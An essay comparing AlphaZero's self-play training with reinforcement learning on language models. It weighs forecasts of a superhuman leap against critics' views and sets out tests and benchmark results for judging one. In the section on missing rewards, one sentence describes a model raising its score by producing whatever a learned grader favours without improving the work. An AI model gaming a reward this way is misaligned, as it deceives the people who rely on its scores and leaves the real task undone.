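# How to judge whether language models have made an AlphaZero-style leap

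## What AlphaZero achieved and how language models are trained

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, introduced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In less than two weeks of training per game, it became stronger than programs that could already beat human champions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start instead by learning to predict text that people have written. But their developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that produced AlphaZero, and some forecasters expect an AlphaZero-style leap, in which the models pass the best human performance through strategies people had not found and then keep widening the gap.

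That expectation combines two claims. A leap in results means that the work is better than the best humans', however the system produced it. A leap by training means that reinforcement learning created the strategies instead of drawing them from human data. Chess shows that the first can happen without the second. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of continuations and judging positions by features that strong human players had written by hand.

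### AlphaGo, which started from human games

This approach worked poorly for Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so a program cannot examine every possible continuation. It also cannot tell who is ahead by counting material. The first version of AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used neural networks to address both problems. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few candidates. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program can stop looking ahead long before the end of the game.

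The team first trained the policy network to imitate human players, using nearly 30 million positions from an online Go server. After about three weeks, it could guess the human player's move 57% of the time. The team then trained it for a day with reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a system learns from games or tasks it sets itself. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training raised the probability of the winner's moves and lowered the probability of the loser's. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The team then trained the value network to predict the result of a game, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

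During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line at a time. Silver and colleagues found that the network that imitated humans was better at proposing moves inside the search than the one that had gone on to reinforcement learning, even though the latter was the stronger player. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one.

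AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, although it lost two of the five faster, informal games they played alongside the match. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1.

The second game of that match contained Move 37, still the standard example of a machine finding something people had missed. Google estimated from its own data that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, says in the Sequoia Capital interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that the team also thought at first that the program had made an error.

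Accounts of the match often leave out Lee's Move 78, which won him the fourth game. Google gave it the same probability as Move 37, 1 in 10,000. So a low probability means that a move is unusual for humans, not that they can't find it. These accounts also tend to leave out that this version of AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from its own. It also searched ahead before every move. Move 37 came from all three together, and we can't tell from the match how much each contributed. The most famous case of machine novelty was therefore not an example of *tabula rasa* learning, which starts from the rules alone, with no human examples.

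### AlphaGo Zero and its training loop

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch, without human games. It started with the rules, the scoring system, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning. A single network, which began with random weights, now took a position s and produced both move probabilities p and a value v, its estimate of who would win.

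One turn of the training loop starts with a position in a game that the program is playing against itself. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation moves down the tree of possible continuations, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at every step. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. At first, the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As a move's visits add up, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages for all the moves that led there.

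After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's first proposals p, because they take into account what happened further down the tree. The program picks its move using π, and then does the same for the other side. At the end of the game the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game now has two labels, the search's probabilities and the eventual result, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

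l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large when its proposals differed from the search results. The third, scaled by a small constant c, keeps the weights from growing too large. The network thus learns to produce immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. In the next round, the search starts from better proposals and produces even better results, which become the next targets. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per round, and a new network replaced the current best one for generating games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against it.

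After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and entered it in a tournament with its predecessors. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

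| Program | Human games in training | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

Of the systems in this table, AlphaGo Master is the most similar to a modern language model. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but learned from human games first, and it still became far stronger than the best professionals. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher, but that gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the human data held Master back, because Master also used some handcrafted features that Zero lacked.

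Silver and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which they trained a copy of the same network design purely to predict expert moves. That copy predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. This is about as direct as evidence for a leap by training gets, because the two players differed only in the source of their learning and were matched against each other. Search mattered too, since without any lookahead the network of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program.

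### AlphaZero: one method for three games

AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using the board's symmetries, allowed for draws, and updated one network continuously instead of testing new networks against old ones. They trained a separate copy for each game, with almost identical settings. In its first chess match, 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program.

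A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported fuller tests in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with each side given three hours per game. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It needed 4 hours of training to overtake Stockfish, 2 to overtake Elmo, and 30 to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Full training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go.

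Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, pointed out in Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that those hours are less modest given the hardware, since 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. During play, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its advantage was better judgment about which positions to examine.

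All of these opponents were programs. We infer that AlphaZero exceeds the best humans because it beat programs that had already beaten them. That inference is safe in board games because the rules and scoring are the same whoever is playing.

### How developers train a language model

Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without human games, a language model starts with as much human writing as its developers can usefully collect. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. Formally, training minimises −log p(next token | preceding tokens), averaged over trillions of examples. Predicting text well takes knowledge of grammar and facts, and some grasp of how arguments and worked solutions proceed. The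 result is called a base model. It corresponds to AlphaGo's first policy network, which learned to predict the move a person would play next.

A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on example conversations and on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning was first used in chatbots to train them on these judgments. Antonoglou points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that the algorithm ChatGPT's makers used for this had been developed on video games and simulated robots.

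The comparison with AlphaZero rests mainly on a different stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose solution can be checked automatically, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests. It writes several attempts, usually reasoning at length before each answer, and the checker scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, so the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. This is close to how AlphaGo's policy network was trained in 2016, with a written solution in place of a game and a checker in place of the rules of Go.

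AlphaZero's search gave the network a better set of probabilities to copy at every move. The basic version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no such search, and the model gets only one score at the end of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Antonoglou argues for using reinforcement learning anyway because the internet holds plenty of text but much less that spells out someone's reasoning in detail, so a model has to practise to reason better.

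### Where the two kinds of training differ

Language models are first trained on human writing, which makes it hard to tell where their ideas come from. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so they cannot have supplied its brilliant moves. If a language model writes a brilliant proof after reinforcement learning, the key step may have come from a paper it read in training, from a new combination of known techniques, or from something it discovered while practising. AlphaGo Master also began with human games, which gives some support to those who expect a leap from language models. But Master could then play against itself for as long as its makers wanted.

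A language model normally has no such opponent. In self-play the other side is always as strong as the learner, and every game of Go has a winner, so there is always something to learn from and the difficulty rises as the learner improves. A fixed collection of problems does not get harder. If all 16 attempts in the earlier example succeed, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if all 16 fail, so the model can learn only from problems it can already solve occasionally. Developers can write harder problems, or have models generate them, but someone then has to check that the new problems are sound and neither too easy nor too hard.

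Reliable rewards are also available for only some tasks. Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero's method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. The search also relied on exact rules to simulate moves. Parts of mathematics and programming come close to these conditions. A program can check a final answer, run tests on code, or verify every step of a proof in Lean, a programming language built for that purpose. No comparable check exists for whether a historical interpretation is right or a research question is worth asking. In such fields, developers can use a second model that predicts human ratings, or have a language model grade the work. The model being trained can then raise its score by producing whatever the grader rates highly, even if the work doesn't improve.

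Finally, there is no single score for thinking that can keep rising as an Elo rating can. A program that beats its predecessor three times out of four gains 200 points, and its successor can do the same, even when no human can compete. The Elo scale has no maximum, so it could measure AlphaGo's rise from 3,144 to 5,185 in about two years. Draws can still limit ratings, though. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress ratings at the top. An exam score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot distinguish between two models that both get full marks, even if one is much more able.

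## What the leap forecast and its critics each predict

Despite these differences, several researchers expect language models to repeat what happened in Go. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, made the case in early 2025 with a series of examples. AlphaGo started from human games and beat Lee Sedol, and then programs that learned from self-play alone beat AlphaGo. Programs that imitated people playing the video game Minecraft did fairly well, and then DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game without human examples. Programs trained on human proofs were followed by AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that adapted AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers have now trained language models on most of the good text they can get, and Hoogland left readers to infer what comes next.

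He worried that safety researchers had stopped treating AlphaZero as a guide to the future, adding, "I think we will regret this". People who reason from chatbots expect AI to resemble the humans whose writing it learned from, while those who reason from AlphaZero expect it to surpass humans quickly.

Hoogland classes today's reasoning models with AlphaGo, because their reinforcement learning comes after imitation. He expects developers to drop the imitation eventually, as DeepMind did in Go. The precedents he cites only partly support this. DreamerV3's developers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond in Minecraft and made blocks easier to break. AlphaProof, the precedent closest to language models, started from human data, as AlphaGo did and AlphaZero did not. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about a hundred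 thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

### The case for a leap

Silver and Sutton's essay is the fullest statement of the forecast. David Silver was first author of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They predict that new agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", meaning data the agents generate by acting and seeing what happens. They argue that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that it can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet.

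Their more interesting argument is that when an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it, the model learns to produce what the expert expects to work, so it can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with Move 37, which expert raters might well have marked down as a mistake. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action led to, such as exam results for an AI tutor or the measured strength of a material that an AI designed. They also expect agents to find better ways of thinking than human language allows. They suggest that an agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that without experiments it couldn't have found out that it was wrong.

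Silver expects a leap, but he doubts that language models will make it in their present form. In 2025 he said on a DeepMind podcast that human knowledge constrains language models, and that going beyond it would take "a different type of method". He told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, as Physics World reports, that giving an AI existing knowledge does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His departure from DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence became public in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion that April.

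Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects language models to produce a Move 37 in their reasoning. In January 2025 he defined such a move as one that is "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans", and added that only large-scale reinforcement learning can produce it. In a December 2025 passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he reported that models trained with verifiable rewards had spontaneously developed problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth to work things out. People have long done both, so these examples suggest that models can learn strategies by practising, but not that they had found a Move 37.

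In the Sequoia Capital interview, AlphaGo developer Ioannis Antonoglou says that with the right setup, developers could "exchange compute for intelligence", as they did with AlphaZero, which reliably improved with more computing power. The setup needs a substitute for AlphaZero's tree search, which gave the network better moves to copy. A language model might consider several continuations and keep those that a second model, or the model itself, rates highest. But he also says that models collapsed when people simply trained them on their own output. The forecast therefore depends on a way to pick out the better attempts.

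By November 2026 some observers thought that mathematics had reached this point. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wrote that this might be mathematics' Move 37 moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Even this forecast covers only what can be tested, which is the same limit many critics set.

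### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Some critics accept that reinforcement learning raises scores but think it is mostly elicitation, which means making a model reliably use abilities it already learned from text. They point out that training can reward a correct solution only after the model produces one. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 will contain a success about 1.6% of the time, and with enough batches the model can learn to solve the problem reliably. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one batch in 62,500 will contain a success, and in practice the model won't learn to solve the problem.

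Proponents of the leap forecast reply that rounds of training build on each other. Suppose a proof takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof once in 100,000 attempts on average. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model will find the proof once in 32 attempts. The base model could already do every step, but the full proof was out of its practical reach. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case. Its random starting network could play any legal move, but nobody would say it already knew Go. Whether training "only sharpens" a model therefore depends on how many attempts we allow the base model. Researchers vary this number when they measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

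In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff (2026) defends a stronger claim. He suggests that current models recombine known moves and search among objects of a kind that someone has already specified. If so, they cannot produce a new kind of object, however long they run. His examples include Évariste Galois's work on equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula in radicals solves these equations, but some can be solved in radicals, and no list of examples could explain which ones. Galois explained it by associating each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions, and so created a new branch of mathematics. By contrast, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic score selects among them.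 Nearly all of their best-known results are constructions of a kind named in the problem.

Gangloff acknowledges that he inferred the premise from this pattern and hasn't proved it. I would also give the record less weight because engineers built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to search for such constructions, so their results are little evidence of what a differently built system could do.

### Missing rewards and missing opponents

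Other critics doubt that the method can work far beyond mathematics and code. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe why rewards are hard to design. A check on the final answer doesn't identify which steps deserved credit. A learned reward model can score more kinds of tasks, but it is trained on a limited set of examples. As training changes the main model, its answers become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy.

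Grounded rewards would improve accuracy but not speed. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games of self-play per second, but drug trials, as Silver and Sutton concede, can't produce results overnight. Medicine and history also lack an opponent that gets stronger as the learner does.

The lack of exact rules may be an easier part of the gap to close. Antonoglou points out that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of each game instead of using the exact rules to look ahead, and still mastered Go, chess and shogi. But MuZero still received the result of each game. Critics who stress rewards can accept a leap in mathematics and code while expecting much less in fields where nobody can score the work reliably.

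### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction works out a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that gives a science new axioms, the assumptions from which the rest follows.

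His example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced it, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might well have explained Mercury's drift with an extra planet rather than a new geometry of space and time.

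Deduction could not supply the theory's starting assumptions either. Einstein reached the central one, the equivalence principle, by imagining what an observer would experience. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects "fall" together, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy calls this thinking by doing, and argues that a model that has only read about falling can't do it. He proposes connecting AI to world models, which simulate physical surroundings and let the AI intervene in them.

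Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it could perhaps also have noticed that Maxwell's equations for light conflict with Newton's absolute time. It might even have caught the error that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy also limits his proposal about world models to the physical sciences, though he believes every field needs some version of the jump.

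Even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, an AlphaZero-style leap could still happen, because it would not require a model to invent axioms. AlphaZero found better strategies under rules that people had fixed, and a model that outdid every mathematician at proving theorems from accepted axioms would be doing the same.

Zahavy's point about missing errors also applies best to systems that learn by prediction. Reinforcement learning follows a reward, and AlphaGo didn't need an anomaly in its human games to play Move 37. It is harder to say what reward would have favoured the equivalence principle in 1907, years before anyone measured the Sun bending starlight, so the problem Zahavy describes is largely one of missing rewards. The claim that physical imagination is necessary rests mainly on one physicist's account of his own thinking. Gangloff doubts that mathematics has any single equivalent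 of physical imagination, because Alan Turing arrived at his machine by formalising what a human clerk does when following rules, while Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to classify abstract systems.

### Why results and training need separate tests

A leap in results doesn't require reinforcement learning to create new abilities. Deep Blue surpassed the best human chess players without it, and a language model could make such a leap by drawing on what it has read. Suppose a model solves a famous problem with a technique from a distant field, and no living specialist knew both fields well enough to see the connection. The result would exceed what the best humans had managed, even if the model learned both the technique and the habit of looking for such connections from human text. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already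 has could accept this without changing their mind.

A system can also discover its own methods without outperforming people. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, but ordinary players find them all the time. Early in its training, AlphaGo Zero played strategies it had taught itself but still lost to programs that had learned from people. A language model could likewise develop an original way of reasoning through reinforcement learning and do no better with it than a good student.

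Yates's judgment about the Riemann proof concerns results, whereas Karpathy's definition of Move 37 requires both, so the tests below treat the two claims separately. "Critics" here means people who expect only faster and cheaper use of existing human knowledge. Someone whose only objection is that rewards are missing would expect the outcomes in the second column for mathematics and code, and those in the third column elsewhere.

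| Test | The forecast predicts | The critics predict | Compatible with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work better, or only faster, cheaper and broader? | Models reach a quality that the best experts can't match with ample time and money | Experts match it once they have enough time and money | Models do expert-level work in an hour for a few dollars |
| Do experts judge the result new? | Experts find ideas that surprise them and that they go on to use | Experts recognise known techniques, perhaps in a new combination | A correct answer to an open question that few people had tried |
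| Was the strategy in the training data? | A thorough search finds no source for the key idea | A search finds the idea or a close relative in earlier writing | A partial search finds nothing |
| Did reinforcement learning create the ability? | The trained model solves problems that its base model fails even with a very large number of attempts | The base model solves the same problems if it gets enough attempts | The trained model succeeds more often on its first attempt |
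| What does more reinforcement learning buy? | Performance keeps rising past the best humans | Gains fade, or become too expensive, once training has drawn out what the base model knew | Steady gains below the best human level |
| Does the gap over the best humans grow? | Each generation of models extends the lead in quality | Quality levels off near the best human work | One victory, or full marks in an exam |

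Comparing a model with its base model and measuring the returns to further training help to judge whether training has produced a leap. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning already requires a great deal of computing power for each gain. Tests of quality, expert-judged novelty and the gap over humans help to judge whether there has been a leap in results.

A search of the training data is relevant to both, but it is the hardest check to carry out. Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about models deriving new science fail a basic scientific standard, because outsiders can't search the training data and so can't disprove that a finding is new. This objection is weaker for a famous open problem, since specialists would probably know of an earlier proof. But they would find it much harder to rule out an earlier source for the proof's key idea.

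## Telling better work from faster, cheaper and broader work

A model can beat experts by doing better work, or by doing equally good work faster, more cheaply or in more fields at once. In October 2025 the hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, made this distinction in a segment about Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman on Move 37* (2025), Brockman expected models to solve hard problems in coding, materials science and medicine within a year, alone or alongside top researchers. The hosts argued that the evidence so far showed only that work was getting faster. GPT-5 had solved a problem that would have delayed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for another hour or two, and a physics professor had finished a three-month problem in twenty minutes. They counted neither as a Move 37, because an expert could have reached the same result more slowly.

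That last clause is a guess about something that didn't happen. To test it, someone has to give the experts the extra time and see how far they get.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5* compares these forms to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

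Bostrom sets a very high bar for all three kinds of superintelligence. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* follows him in defining the collective kind as a system that vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. But the same division applies to weaker systems. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely through speed, whereas AlphaZero beat the much faster Stockfish through quality.

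### Plotting quality against time or money

We can measure the difference on a task whose solutions vary in quality, using q(t), the quality of the best solution a solver has found after t hours. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling, the best quality the solver can reach with any amount of time or money.

Suppose an expert scores 40 after 2 hours, 60 after 20 and 70 after 200, and would never score more than 75. A model that works in the same way but ten times faster has the curve q(10t), so it scores 60 after 2 hours and 70 after 20, with the same limit of 75. Someone who tested both for two hours would see the model score 60 against the expert's 40 and might conclude that it was the better engineer. If the model scored 85, a speed-up could not explain the result, because the expert would never reach that score.

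The judge needs to know whether the model's curve only starts earlier or also ends higher. Nobody can run either curve forever, but a judge can check whether the scores are still rising at the longest budget tested, and estimate how long the best humans would need to match the model. The model is faster if they would need three more days, but its curve probably ends higher if they would still fall short after years of serious work.

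### Choosing a fair comparison

Giving both sides equal hours makes sense for contests and emergencies, where everyone has the same deadline. But one copy of a model or thousands can run in the same hour, and models don't always use all the time they get. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two AI agents (models that can run programs and work through many steps unaided) each finished a research project after spending less than half of the budget for model use. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline. A low score from such a run may reflect the decision to stop early more than a limit on ability.

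Equal cost is the natural comparison for someone deciding whom to hire, and it prevents a developer from winning just by using more chips. The comparison has to include all the costs, though. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find ten new mathematical results in summer 2026 would cost about $2,000. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that this leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. He also quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who wondered what human mathematicians would have produced with the same resources. Mowshowitz guesses that extra money would achieve little in the short term, because good mathematicians already work hard on proofs and training more of them takes years. If so, a model can win an equal-cost comparison in mathematics partly because mathematicians can't quickly turn extra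 money into more results.

The judge must also decide whether to compare the model with one expert or with a whole field. Comparing it with one expert is enough if the question is whether it could replace that person. But a model that knows fifty specialties will beat any single physicist across all of them, even if it never beats a specialist in their own specialty. Solving an open problem means doing something nobody in the field has done, but few people may have seriously tried. One mathematician quoted by Mowshowitz joked that when AI solves a problem in their own area, it has merely beaten "dan", the only person to have seriously attempted it in the past decade.

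The right test of a leap in results is to compare the model's solution with the best one anyone in the field can produce with ample time and money. Comparing solvers at equal hours or equal cost helps with the more practical question of which one to use.

### What happens when the budget grows

The evaluation organisation METR published RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per task, but that the humans scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

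Anthropic found the same pattern in a hiring test that asked engineers to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in clock cycles. Fewer cycles mean a faster program.

| Solver and time allowed | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Best human, 2 hours, with help from an earlier Claude model | About 1,790 |
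| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours, with improved supporting software | 1,363 |
| Best human, unlimited time | Substantially fewer than Claude's best |

In one session, Opus 4.5 stopped early after concluding that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model the achievable cycle count, it found a way around the problem. A solver can therefore stop improving before it reaches its limit, and one piece of information can help more than hours of extra work. The human in the first row also used AI, which will make purely human curves harder to obtain.

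Programming contests offer a more public record. In the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, contestants compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. An OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour final in 2025, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?*. For 2026 the organisers allowed two days and chose a problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI's system easily beat all of them. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that the figure was hard to predict. If he was right, the system won because it was faster, not because its work was better, at least by the strict standard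 of a higher ceiling.

The next day, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithmic division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The contest lasted seven hours, so the result doesn't show whether the finalists would have solved those two in a month.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. They used Elo ratings to compare the best solutions found at each budget, then asked how much an agent would gain just by restarting many times and keeping its best attempt.

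Suppose two equally skilled solvers make n and m independent attempts. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first solver made the best one with probability n/(n + m). Its odds of winning are n to m, which corresponds to a lead of 400 log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. A solver that makes ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points, even though it is no more skilled.

The agents often gained rating faster than this at first, but more slowly later. Once their gains fell below this rate, a developer would do better to start a new attempt than continue the old one. On a machine-learning task in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a second six hours raised one agent's average score from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas taking the better of two separate six-hour attempts gave 57.6. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains on research tasks typically levelled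 off after about nine hours, and the agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and debugging.

Liu and colleagues studied the submission histories of the top 50 contestants in seven AtCoder contests, each lasting 10 to 14 days, and found that later doublings of time brought humans larger gains than earlier ones. In the one contest where they compared people and agents by elapsed time, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 levelled off within their runs of up to three days, and the top ten humans eventually overtook them. This is the best direct evidence that humans could reach higher scores than agents on such tasks, but it comes from a single contest and from models older than GPT-6 Astra. Top finishers are also the people whose late work is most likely to have raised their scores, so their histories may exaggerate how much a typical expert gains from extra days.

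Newer models still benefit from longer runs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 engineering tasks, from speeding up databases to designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It ran six models at a range of limits, starting from 1/128 of the full time, and all six scored higher with more time. OpenAI's models led when time was short, but Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full limit, 54.6%. No humans took the test, and a score of 100% is an estimate of what current technology can achieve. The results therefore show how the models' scores rise with time, but not whether they eventually exceed what the best engineers would score.

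### A near-perfect score in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished research calculations requested from physicists, with answers that a program could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

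In one problem, the solver must redo in four dimensions a published calculation about a black-hole-like object in five-dimensional spacetime. This requires finding the original paper, adapting its equations and solving them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to extend an existing result.

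Astra has an enormous advantage in speed and cost, and also in breadth, since no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. But the test can't show how far Astra's ability extends. A score of 49 out of 50 leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. More importantly, every problem came with a solution that a human expert had already worked out, sometimes with help from AI. A model can reach that solution sooner, but it can't earn a higher mark by going beyond it.

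One result hinted at better work. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Astra was more accurate on those problems than the experts were on their first try, although the experts could correct their work when they looked again. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. To find out whether models can also do calculations that the best experts can't, someone would have to test them on problems that leading experts had failed to complete after a long and serious effort.

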